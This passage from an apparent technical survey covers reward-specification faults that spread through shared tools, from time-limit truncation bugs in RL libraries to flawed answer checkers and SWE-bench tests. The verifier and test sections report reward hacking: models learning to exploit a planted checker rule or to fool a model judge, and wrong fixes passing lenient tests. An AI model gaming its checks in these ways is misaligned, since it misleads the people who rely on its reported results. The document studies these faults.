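An agent can learn these values only if it observes the current time step, and most agents don't. If all states look alike and episodes last T steps, one step in T has a target of 1 and the others have a target of 1 + 0.99V, where V is the estimated value. The estimate converges to the solution of V = 1 + 0.99 × (1 − 1/T) × V, which is about 33.6 for episodes of 50 steps and about 91 for episodes of 1,000 steps. The time limit has the same effect here as unintentionally lowering the discount factor.

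This underestimate can change which option the agent chooses because it affects only options that give reward after the limit. Suppose the agent chooses once, at the start, between a room that gives a reward of 1 per step indefinitely and a door that gives 60 and ends the task. The room is worth 100 under the designer's reward, so it is the better choice. With 50-step training episodes, the algorithm estimates the room's value at 40 at most, and the agent takes the door. With 1,000-step episodes and the same reward function, the estimate is 91 or more, and the agent correctly chooses the room.

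Negative rewards produce the opposite mistake. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step in the room and 60 for using the door. It should leave, because staying would lose it 100. But with 50-step episodes, staying appears to lose it less than 40, so the agent waits in the room until time runs out.

### Two meanings of a time limit

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two purposes a time limit can have, each with its own remedy.

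A time limit can be part of the task, as when a player has to score as much as possible in five minutes. Nothing after the limit counts, so treating it as a real ending is correct. But the best action may then depend on how much time is left, so the agent needs that information. Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to the agent's observation and call this *time-awareness*.

Alternatively, the time limit may exist only for training. Frequent restarts give the agent more varied experience, but the designer wants behaviour that would keep working indefinitely. The algorithm should then bootstrap when time runs out, using the target r + γV(s′) as on any other step. Pardo and colleagues call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*.

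They compared the two remedies with ordinary learning in a small gridworld. One corner gives a reward of 50 and the opposite corner gives 20. Each move costs 1, standing still costs nothing, and an episode ends after three steps or when the agent reaches a goal. All three agents used Q-learning and trained on the same reward until their value estimates converged.

| Agent | At the time limit | Learned behaviour |
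|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Counts later reward as 0 and cannot see the clock | Heads for the nearer goal, even with too little time to reach it |
| Time-aware | Counts later reward as 0 and can see the clock | Heads for the nearer goal if there is time, otherwise stands still |
| Partial-episode bootstrapping | Estimates later reward | Heads for the more rewarding goal |

The ordinary agent's behaviour is wrong for either purpose. It bootstraps on two steps out of three, so the value of a goal spreads to cells too far away for the agent to reach it in one episode. By Pardo and colleagues' formula, a cell next to the larger goal has a value of 49, and a cell four moves away still has a value of about 12, although an episode allows only three moves.

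Their simplest example shows why an agent may need to see a clock. The agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but after the jump it loses 1 on every remaining step. The best policy is to jump on the last step. An agent that cannot see the clock cannot learn this, and its best policy is never to jump.

### The robot experiments

Pardo and colleagues then tested time-awareness on 19 simulated control tasks from Gym, most limited to 1,000 steps. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Time-awareness significantly improved performance and stability. Without it, agents often did as well at first but then stopped improving, because a better robot stays up longer and so reaches the time limit more often. With a discount factor of 1, PPO without time-awareness often failed drastically.

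The one-legged Hopper, limited to 300 steps, shows how much behaviour can change. The time-aware robot learned to hop forward and then dive just before time ran out. The ordinary robot never learned to do this, and with a discount factor of 1 it sometimes stood still and collected the bonus for staying alive. Diving at the end is the best policy if only 300 steps count, but it would be useless for a robot that has to keep going.

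Pardo and colleagues used partial-episode bootstrapping with 300-step episodes to train Hopper and the two-legged Walker to keep moving indefinitely, then ran the trained agents for up to a million steps. In both tasks, these agents clearly outperformed ordinary PPO agents trained with either 300-step episodes or the default limit of 1,000 steps. One Hopper, trained on episodes of only 200 steps, kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

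The difference was also large in a task that never ends, where a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually just enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. An agent that treats the fiftieth step as the end of the task has little incentive to leave the ball well placed for the next target once the cube reaches the first.

Pardo and colleagues also list reasons why ordinary agents often do reasonably well. The time limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, the discount factor may be low enough to make later rewards unimportant, or the observation may contain a clue to how much time has passed, such as the distance covered.

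A different remedy, used in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), is to let each episode run past its nominal limit. The paper shows that stopping after k extra steps omits at most γᵏ / (1 − γ) times the largest reward from the return. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 1, it takes 459 extra steps to bring this bound below 1. Bootstrapping needs no extra steps, but it depends on the quality of the agent's own value estimates.

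### How the maintainers repaired the interface

Gym had reported truncation all along, in an entry of `info` called `TimeLimit.truncated`. The Farama Foundation found that many implementations ignored this entry, and blames the lack of documentation. When its maintainers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" on 21 July 2022, only the TensorFlow Agents tutorial handled truncation correctly (DQN is Q-learning with a neural network). Google had noticed the flaw in Gym and designed its own interface to return a discount factor instead of `done`.

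Four web pages are a very small sample, but they were the ones a beginner was most likely to copy. Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* make the broader claim that a "majority" of deep reinforcement learning implementations are incorrect, but give no count.

Version 0.25 introduced a step function with five return values, and version 0.26 made it the standard. In place of done, it returns separate signals for termination and truncation. The maintainers had considered gentler changes, such as a special kind of done that also carried the reason for the ending. They rejected these because old programs would have continued to run without errors while ignoring the new information. A program that expects four values stops with an error when it receives five, so somebody has to edit it. (This abrupt change also makes the repair a natural experiment on the effect of a shared input.)

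Updating a program to the new interface does not guarantee that it will learn correctly. Farama Foundation's migration guide begins with a "simple migration" that sets `done` to true if either `terminated` or `truncated` is true, and says that this works for many cases. It is enough for deciding when to reset, but if the program also uses `done` in its learning target, it will again treat truncation as termination. The guide then recommends a better version that keeps the signals separate. Gymnasium also includes functions that convert the two new signals back to the old one.

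### Libraries that still merged the signals

Several libraries kept merging the two endings in their PPO code long after the interface had changed. CleanRL publishes short implementations meant to be easy to read and modify. In a proposed correction to it, Josh00-Lu (2024) noted that nobody had yet resolved the problem in its PPO. Users of another library, PureJaxRL, discuss the same fault in *PPO Implementation Ignores Time Limits*. The reply was that correct handling does not usually make a significant difference to performance and would double the memory needed for observations.

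The fault was left in Mava, a library for training several agents together, for a different reason. In April 2024, sash-a, one of its developers, explained that none of the environments the team was using had truncation. A fault like this has no effect until someone adds an environment with a time limit, and that person may never look at the PPO code.

The most recent example comes from RLlib, the reinforcement learning library in Ray. In *Fix two substantial edge cases in PPO's value target calculation*, MatthewCWeston (2026) reported in January that RLlib's PPO marked every episode as terminated, whether or not it was. A reviewer tested this with an environment that counts from 0 to 10 and gives a reward of 1 per step. The value target for state 5 was 4.90 in a complete episode, but 1.00 in an episode that the program had cut off after that step. The program cut the episode off because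 it had reached the end of a 16-step batch of data, not because of a time limit. The batch size, which designers normally choose for speed or memory, was therefore affecting the objective.

Another user wrote that the bug seemed to "massively affect" performance and that training on complete episodes helped. Fixing it was awkward because RLlib's PPO shares the faulty component with a second algorithm, which appeared to need the opposite marking, so MatthewCWeston suggested a switch between the two markings. Ray's release notes for version 2.55.0, from April 2026, list eight fixes to RLlib but not this one, so the bug may have remained in that release.

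Other recent code distinguishes termination from truncation. *rl-triton* (2026), a library released in August, uses a value of 0 after a termination and an estimated value after a truncation. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same distinction as standard practice for off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored experience. These algorithms usually store the next observation with every step. PPO programs often don't, which may explain why the remaining faults are in PPO.

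Copying code can spread fixes as well as bugs. A comment in duo-ai's *Source code for duo_ai.algorithms.ppo* links the code's handling of truncation to a bug report and solution in Stable-Baselines3, another widely used library.

Opinions differ sharply on how much the fault matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail, which is hard to reconcile with the reply to PureJaxRL's users. Both views could be right, but for different tasks. In the example with a reward of 1 per step, an agent that cannot observe the elapsed time underestimates the true value by 9% with 1,000-step episodes and by 66% with 50-step episodes.

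### Automatic resets

Training programs often run many copies of an environment in parallel, and each copy must be reset when its episode ends. Towers (2025) explains in *Deep Dive* that Gymnasium can reset a copy in the same call that ends the episode, in the next call, or only when the program triggers a reset.

When an environment resets in the same call that ends an episode, step returns the first observation of the new episode and stores the last observation of the old one in info. A program that overlooks this will bootstrap from the wrong state. Suppose a robot is toppling over when time runs out, so its state has a true value of 2, while a fresh start has a value of 80. With a reward of 1 for the last step, the target should be 1 + 0.99 × 2, or about 3, but the program calculates 1 + 0.99 × 80, or about 80. Every position at the time limit then gets the same credit, however good or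 bad it is. As a result, a policy that keeps its balance can rank below one that lunges forward and is about to fall. Real terminations are unaffected if the program handles them correctly, because it multiplies the wrong value by 0.

With a next-call reset, Gymnasium's default, the program has to leave one call per episode out of its training data. Otherwise it learns from a transition that never happened, from the end of one episode to the start of the next, which can also give a bad final position the value of a starting position.

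Towers warns that training code has to be written for a particular reset mode. Gymnasium versions before 1.0 reset in the same call that ends an episode, so a designer who combines an older training program with a newer environment may get the wrong transitions even though each works correctly on its own. He also notes that programs with same-call resets can ignore the stored final observation if they accept the error of not bootstrapping at time limits, so the simplest program to write contains that error.

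### Reward clipping and running normalisation

Reward clipping can change which of two policies scores higher without changing the designer's reward formula. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 10 every ten steps, and another earns 1 every two steps. The first averages 1 per step and the second 0.5. After rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, the first averages 0.1 and the second still averages 0.5, so the second now scores higher.

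Clipping always preserves the ranking of policies if every reward is already within the limits. It also does so if the only possible rewards are, say, −10, 0 and 10, because clipping them to −1, 0 and 1 is the same as dividing them by 10.

*Running normalisation* divides each reward by an estimate of how much returns vary, and updates the estimate during training. Once the estimate has settled, this is ordinary rescaling and mostly harmless. However, it can change the objective if another part of the program adds a reward after the division. For example, an exploration bonus of 0.1 equals 0.2 in the designer's original units while the divisor is 2, but 5 if the divisor grows to 50. The agent may then favour exploration over behaviour that the designer values more. This differs from the normalisation bug that Gymnasium 1.3.0 corrected, because here the tool works as its author intended.

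Some methods subtract the average reward instead, which is called *reward centring*. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) explain in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that methods based on centring were proposed for tasks that never end. In a task that can end, subtracting a constant can change the best policy, as a step penalty does. If a robot earns 1 for every step it stays balanced, the average is 1 and the centred reward is always 0, so falling no longer reduces the robot's total reward.

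Rescaling rewards can also affect learning even when it doesn't change the objective. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* warns that the effect of an optional PPO setting that limits how far value estimates can move in an update depends on the scale of the rewards. With that setting on, doubling every reward may make the best policy harder for PPO to find.

### Are these reward bugs or learning bugs?

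One could reasonably object that an interface cannot cause a reward bug if the designer's formula is intact, because the reward still ranks the policies correctly and the algorithm has failed to find the best one.

One test of whether an interface has changed the objective is whether the fault would remain after unlimited training. In Pardo and colleagues' gridworld, the three agents had the same reward and trained until their estimates converged, but they still preferred different behaviour. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent that treats a time limit used in training as a real ending maximises the reward up to that limit instead of the full return. A better optimiser would pursue that shorter objective more effectively. The effect of reward clipping would also remain after unlimited training, because a learner that receives only clipped rewards cannot recover the original ones.

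The objection is stronger for faults that mainly slow learning down. Pardo and colleagues repeated an earlier gridworld experiment in which Q-learning got worse as its store of past experience grew. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, learning was much faster and the size of the store hardly mattered. Slow learning does not by itself show that the agent was pursuing a different objective. Stable-Baselines3's scale-dependent setting is also a learning problem.

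In some tasks, choosing between termination and truncation is part of specifying what the designer wants. *Gymnasium* gives the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the episode terminates at the finish, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later. The agent slows down if the finish is a truncation, because it drives as though the race will continue. The designer has to decide which behaviour is right, since the reward formula does not specify it.

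Designers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real failure as a truncation. Farama lists a robot going out of bounds as a truncation, which makes sense if the boundary is only the edge of the test area. If the boundary is the edge of a roof, the algorithm will credit the robot with future reward it could never collect after falling, and training may give the robot little incentive to avoid the edge.

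Two designers who write different, correct reward functions can thus get the same fault from a shared library. Their agents will tend to fail on the same tasks, those where much of the reward comes after the time limit used in training. Comparing the reward functions would not reveal the fault. Testing the trained agents could also miss it if the tests stop at the same limit, since a Hopper that dives forward on step 300 gets an excellent score in a 300-step test.

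## Test harnesses and answer checkers used as rewards

Designers who train a language model on mathematics or programming often take the reward from a verifier or a test harness instead of writing a formula for it.

### From an answer to a reward

Suppose the reference answer to a question is 42. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with "The answer is 42." A parser extracts the final answer, and a verifier compares it with the reference. A reward function turns the result into a number, usually 1 or 0. In programming tasks, the reward is usually 1 if the model's code passes every test.

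Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found errors at four points in this process: the reference answers, the extraction of the model's answer, the checker, and any access that lets the model alter the checker. Teams can share code or data at each point. Reference answers come with a public dataset, parsers and checkers with a library, and harnesses with a benchmark. In HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, 11% of the reference solutions contain errors.

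A parser can alter a correct answer so that the checker rejects it. The parser for school arithmetic problems in Oumi, an open-source training library, has a strict mode, which is the default, and a flexible mode. The flexible mode takes the last number in the response, and its pattern for numbers includes full stops. It therefore extracts "42." from "The answer is 42.", and an exact comparison with "42" would reject that.

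The learning algorithm then compares answers with one another. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer with reward r gets an *advantage*:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

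### A correct answer marked wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example from a mathematics benchmark. Each of seven islands has treasure with probability 1/5, and the question asks for the probability that exactly four do:

35 × (1/5)⁴ × (4/5)³ = 448/15625 = 0.028672

The reference answer is the fraction. The model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but a rule that required matching text rejected it.

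Suppose the model answers this question eight times and gets it right four times, twice as a fraction and twice as a decimal. A correct checker would give the right answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The text-matching rule gives the fractions +1.73 and everything else −0.58, so training discourages the correct decimals as strongly as the wrong answers. If all four correct answers are decimals, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

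On 500 problems, the rule-based checker in the same paper rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

The table breaks down Xin's results for four answer checkers. Two are settings of math-verify, a library from the AI company Hugging Face. The third cleans up the text as the DeepSeek-Math project does, then compares it. The fourth is a "cascade" that tries matching text, then approximately equal numbers, then symbolic algebra. The table also mentions LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting mathematics.

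| Checker | Correct rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures | Answers off by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) | Rejects all |
| math-verify, LaTeX (default) | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) | Rejects all |
| Cascade | 87.3% | Unreduced forms such as 12/36 (52.0%) | Accepts all from 10,000 upwards |
| DeepSeek-Math text comparison | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3%) | Rejects all |

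The cascade accepts 10,001 in place of 10,000 because it allows a relative difference of one in ten thousand. This tolerance is reasonable for a measured length but wrong for a count. The cascade's only failures on correct answers were crashes or timeouts. Their effect on training depends on what the surrounding code does when the checker returns no result.

Xin generated the rewrites by formula and did no training. Real models may rarely put a full stop after an expression, so the percentages can be used to compare the checkers, but not to estimate how many correct answers a training run would lose.

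### Checkers that fail together

Switching libraries may not remove the problem. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers, from verl, Qwen-Math and math-verify. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of correct answers, and as few as 78% on a harder dataset. Qwen-Math and math-verify performed almost equally well. The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

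Similar averages do not prove that the libraries reject the same answers. Even two settings of math-verify gave different verdicts on half of Xin's pairs. Measuring how often the libraries fail on the same answers would require comparing their verdicts answer by answer.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) compared a checker's errors across answers to the same question, instead of across libraries, and found a correlation of 0.53. With eight answers per question, the formula for the effective number of designers gives 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7 independent answers. Sampling more answers therefore does little to average out a checker's mistakes, although some of the correlation may come from some questions being harder than others.

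Panels of language models used as judges have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Kohli in which the votes of nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes.

### What wrong verdicts do to training

Let a be the probability that a checker accepts a wrong answer and b the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is:

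J = 1 − a − b

If the errors are random, J (the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted) determines how strongly training favours correct answers. A checker that accepts 86% of correct answers and no wrong ones has a J of 0.86, so the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. At J = 0 the reward contains no information about correctness, and below 0 it favours wrong answers.

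Experiments have found that models can still learn well when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which flipping the rewards on 40% of questions reduced a model's final accuracy on 500 mathematics problems only from 75.85% to 72.02%. But a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% were flipped.

Unlike random errors, those from a faulty library rule recur whenever the same pattern appears, so the model can learn the pattern. Egashira and colleagues, whose study is also in Gupta and Joshi's review, planted a rule that rewarded wrong answers containing a particular word. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the rule applied only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

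Wrong rejections are usually less harmful, because the model can avoid them by learning the notation the checker accepts, but they can still lower the trained model's accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained a model with math-verify alone and reached an average of 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding a small language model to recheck the answers math-verify rejected raised the average to 57.3%, and longer training did not close the gap. On general science questions, where math-verify accepted only 47% of correct answers, the gap was 3.6 points.

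The model that judged recorded answers most accurately was not always the best reward. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model to judge more accurately, but the model being trained learned to produce text that this judge wrongly accepted. The average score peaked at 55.6%, and after that the reward no longer tracked correctness. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based checker was important for answers that are hard to verify, but made little difference on a dataset with many plain numbers.

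These measurements may not apply to other models, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used models from the Qwen family. One Qwen model improved by 21.4 points on a standard benchmark when trained with *random* rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. An experiment on such a model can therefore make a bad checker look harmless. Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse.

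### Tests from the project's own fix

A coding problem can have many correct solutions, so benchmark designers often use tests from a project's history to check answers. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives the model a bug report and the code as it was before developers fixed the bug, but not the tests. To pass, the model's repair must satisfy the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, without breaking the tests that passed both times.

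Reusing developers' tests as a reward takes little work, and the developers' fix proves that the tests can be passed. But the developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, often after long discussions that the model isn't shown. The tests may therefore depend on details of that change, or leave out cases that the developers checked by reading the code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make a diagram generator use the types that programmers declare. The developers' fix added a function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails before the tests start. In an example from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three problems and the tests check all three, but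 the task describes only one.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which experts had selected for quality. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had material flaws: 35.5% had tests that required unstated implementation details, 18.8% had tests for functions the task didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

The 138 problems were those that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, so the rate of flaws among them does not apply to the whole set. But even if the other 362 were sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be flawed. Three experts had independently reviewed every problem in 2024 to remove such faults. Their agreement did not ensure that the problems were sound, perhaps because a reviewer who has just read the developers' fix can easily mistake its details for requirements.

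OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that uses the same convention. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher had identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers 249. Both groups examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they could not count faults it missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an individual's audit of the full set, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

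Some tests are too lenient, which engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that repairs can pass all of a project's tests and still be wrong. In 36.4% of the clearly incorrect repairs, the error came from an extra change that was not in the developers' fix. Tests written around that fix are unlikely to check such changes.

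### Evidence from training data

OpenAI audited benchmarks, where a bad test distorts a model's score but doesn't necessarily affect training. Rajan (2026) provides more direct evidence in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. He examined repairs used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. The model learned by imitating these repairs, but its developers had kept each one because it passed its tests, so the tests acted as the reward.

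Rajan ran 873 of these repairs alongside the reference fixes. On an input described in the task, 169 (19.4%) gave a different result from the reference fix. Many differences were harmless, such as a different ordering. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. The figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which model reviews had to agree. One wrong fix left a login service without some of its security checks.

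The tasks in that dataset came from bugs that its makers had inserted into working code. *R2E-Gym* (2025), a large training collection, is closer to SWE-bench's convention because its reference fixes are real changes from project histories. Rajan's method found 26 wrong fixes among 485 repairs in R2E-Gym, or 5.4%.

No person labelled any of these cases, and Rajan did not choose the projects at random. He also left out repairs identical to the reference, so the share of wrong fixes among all rewarded repairs is slightly lower than in his sample. More importantly, he sampled only repairs that passed, so his results can show where tests accepted wrong repairs but not how many correct repairs they rejected. Rejecting correct repairs was the main fault OpenAI found in its first audit. Rajan's results support extending part of the benchmark findings to training, but they don't justify applying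 OpenAI's percentages to training sets.

The harness also has its own rules for turning test results into a reward. As *Arctic-SWE* (2026) explains, R2E-Gym requires the results to match a recorded list exactly, so a repair that makes one more test pass than the reference did would fail. Two other training sets, SWE-rebench and Scale-SWE, check only the tests on two lists. If a designer adds a stricter test without putting it on either list, the reward stays the same.

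It is less clear whether lenient tests make the trained model worse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhang in which lenient tests for short Python problems raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The model apparently did not learn to seek out gaps in the tests. Long repair tasks may be different. Rajan notes that *Arctic-SWE* reports better training results with strengthened tests.

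### Rewards that come with a library

Training libraries also supply complete reward functions. Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, part of the documentation for its library TRL, describes one for accuracy, one for format and one that penalises excessive length. The starter script in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses the accuracy function as its only reward. According to verl's *Reward Loop*, the verl library uses a default reward function if the designer doesn't provide one. Its default code also scores only the last output, so a designer whose task has several outputs has to notice this and change it.

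A *format reward* gives credit for a correctly arranged response, typically one with the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The format function in *Reward Function*, ModelScope's documentation for the ms-swift library, uses the template from DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model. The format makes answers easier to extract but does not indicate whether they are correct.

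Designers usually give format a small weight. One function in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.rewards* calculates:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

Under GRPO, a format reward with a weight of 0.1 can have as much effect as the correctness reward, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong and four have the right format. Those four get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if all eight answers had the right format and four were correct. On questions the model cannot yet solve, format therefore counts as much as correctness does on other questions. The effect disappears once every answer has the right format.

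Length rewards can also unintentionally encourage padding. With ms-swift's default settings, the reward for a correct answer falls from 1.0 for the shortest response to 0.5 for the longest, while the reward for a wrong answer rises from −0.5 to 0. The aim is to make the model think longer about problems it gets wrong. But suppose the model has the same probability p of being right at any length. The shortest response then earns p − 0.5(1 − p) on average, and the longest earns 0.5p, which is more whenever p is below one half.

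Defaults also determine the reward when the checker fails. Lynnzake (2025), in *Fail to parse gold solution*, reported that the accuracy function in Open-R1, a public project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, kept failing to read the reference answers in a dataset. When this happened, the code gave every response a reward of 1, which was meant to skip the example, according to a code comment. This works with GRPO if accuracy is the only reward, because equal rewards give every answer an advantage of 0. If the designer adds a format reward, the model learns only format from that question. An algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group could reinforce whatever the model wrote. A later TRL interface, documented by Mintlify, lets a reward function return no value for an example that should be skipped.

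siirl's *Reward Interface*, from another training library, recommends the opposite default, which is to catch errors in the reward function and return a value such as 0. With Xin's cascade, this would turn every crash on a correct answer into a wrong rejection.

### One library or one convention

The documentation for these libraries shows some of what they share. TRL, ms-swift and NVIDIA's function all use math-verify. NVIDIA states that its function behaves like the corresponding one in verl. The reward functions in verl, siirl and Oumi take the same four inputs, with the same names and order, which suggests copying or a deliberate effort to stay compatible. As with MushroomRL's robots, a library with its own copy of verl's reward code would miss later corrections to the original.

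One way to tell whether a library caused an error is to replace it. In Xin's audit, math-verify's default setting rejected 37.2% of answers that differed only in spaces or punctuation, while the DeepSeek-Math comparison rejected 4.4%. Most of these rejections therefore come from math-verify and its settings. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found that all three libraries rejected correct answers in unfamiliar notation. The more likely cause there is the convention of using fixed rules to compare an answer with a single reference.

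Using tests from historical fixes is also a convention, but no single update can correct them all because different developers wrote the tests for each project. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks for a second version. This took engineers 404 hours, or about 50 minutes for each of those tasks. Afterwards, Rajan instructed a language model to look for gaps in the tests, and it still got incorrect fixes past them in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

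People who try to improve the tests can repeat the original mistake. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that used the developers' fixes to write stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. On inspection, its researchers found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on behaviour particular to the developers' fix. They had to revise or remove those tests before using the rest.

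## Which shared inputs matter most

Faulty shared inputs, such as a test harness or a textbook, can be ranked by how many designs they reach, how much they raise the chance of error in each, how severe the errors are, and how long the errors go unnoticed. These rankings often differ. For example, Gymnasium, a widely used library, gave fallen robots a health bonus for years, but the bonus hardly affected which policy was best.

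### One example with several rankings

Suppose 1,000 teams each write a reward, and three shared inputs contain a fault. A course teaches a bad habit, a library has a bad default setting, and a test harness accepts some wrong answers. The numbers in the table are invented, and damage is in arbitrary units.

| | Course | Library | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs reached | 600 | 300 | 40 |
| Added chance of error in each | 5 points | 20 points | 60 points |
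| Extra faulty designs | 30 | 60 | 24 |
| Monthly damage per faulty design | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total monthly damage | 30 | 60 | 96 |
| Months unnoticed | 36 | 12 | 3 |
| Damage before anyone notices | 1,080 | 720 | 288 |

The library causes the most faulty designs, the harness does the most damage in any one month, and the course does the most damage overall because its fault lasts three years. Someone who can correct only one has to decide whether to reduce the number of faulty designs, the damage in a month, or the overall damage.

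Coincident failures involve pairs of designs, so they are counted differently from faulty designs. If all the designs that an input makes faulty fail on the same cases, the library's 60 faulty designs form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs that fail together, and the course's 30 form 435. The library therefore causes twice as many faulty designs as the course but about four times as many pairs that fail together. Two smaller libraries with unrelated faults, each causing 30 faulty designs, would produce 870 pairs in total.

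For real inputs, the added chance of error is usually the hardest of these numbers to find, because it requires knowing how often the same designers would have made the error without the input.

### When the task itself is hard

Designers who share no materials may still make the same error because the task is hard. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined this explanation by tracing the failures of the 27 missile programs to faults in the code. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggested that parts of the problem were harder than others. Other programs failed on the same inputs even though their errors seemed unrelated, because certain special cases cause trouble in several parts of the solution. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to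 reduce correlated failures.

If the same is true of rewards, giving designers a different textbook or library would change little. The conclusion deserves weight because it comes from examining the actual faults. But the experiment did not test it by varying the programmers' environment. They all wrote in Pascal, worked from one specification and used the same supplied comparison function.

Whether a shared input is minor depends partly on how much of the solution it supplies. A programmer who switches compilers still has to solve the same problem, whereas a reward library may solve part of it. Difficulty hardly explains why so many robots received a health bonus after falling, since withholding the bonus is easy. Users of the library had no reason to write the code for the bonus themselves.

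### The same software, 17 years apart

*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) compares two projects whose environments differed much more. Both produced software for the same aircraft instrument, which estimates acceleration from eight sensors and must keep working when some of them fail. Twenty pairs of American graduate students wrote the software in Pascal for a NASA-led project in 1985, and 34 teams of four undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote it in C in 2002.

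Five kinds of fault appeared in both projects. In one, 11 NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams forgot to reduce the sensor readings to 12 bits. The display module produced shared faults most often in both projects, although it was fairly simple and clearly specified. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers neglected it because it seemed easy and unimportant. These similarities suggest that the task itself was a common cause, since the two groups used different languages and presumably had different teachers, although they did share most of the specification.

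Other faults appeared only in the NASA project, including division by zero when all the sensors had failed. Cai and colleagues suggest that the Hong Kong students in 2002 avoided this because programming courses by then taught them to. If so, better teaching removed a shared error. But the Hong Kong teams were also larger, and they had a corrected specification and a better-organised project, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of teaching.

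In Hong Kong, 57 of 100,000 final test cases produced coincident failures, compared with about 2,340 per 100,000 in the NASA project. Individual programs strongly influenced both results. One wrongly initialised variable in one NASA program caused more than half of that project's failures, and every coincident failure in Hong Kong involved the same poorly written program.

The Hong Kong failures were also about as rare as independence would predict. Only four of the 34 programs failed at all, on 618, 1,351, 2,760 and 2 cases. Ignoring the last, the expected number of coincident failures is:

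(618 × 1,351 + 618 × 2,760 + 1,351 × 2,760) / 100,000 ≈ 63

The observed 57 is therefore no evidence of dependence, though four failing programs are too few to rule it out. Shared faults had been common before acceptance, when 13 teams made the same kind of error in setting the display mode. Testing may have removed most of these, as critics of Knight and Leveson had argued it would, but the NASA programs went through almost the same tests and still often failed together.

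### Programs written by language models

Language models make it easier to separate possible causes, because a researcher can change one of them and generate the programs again. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 23 models, each writing the missile program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. In a run of a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

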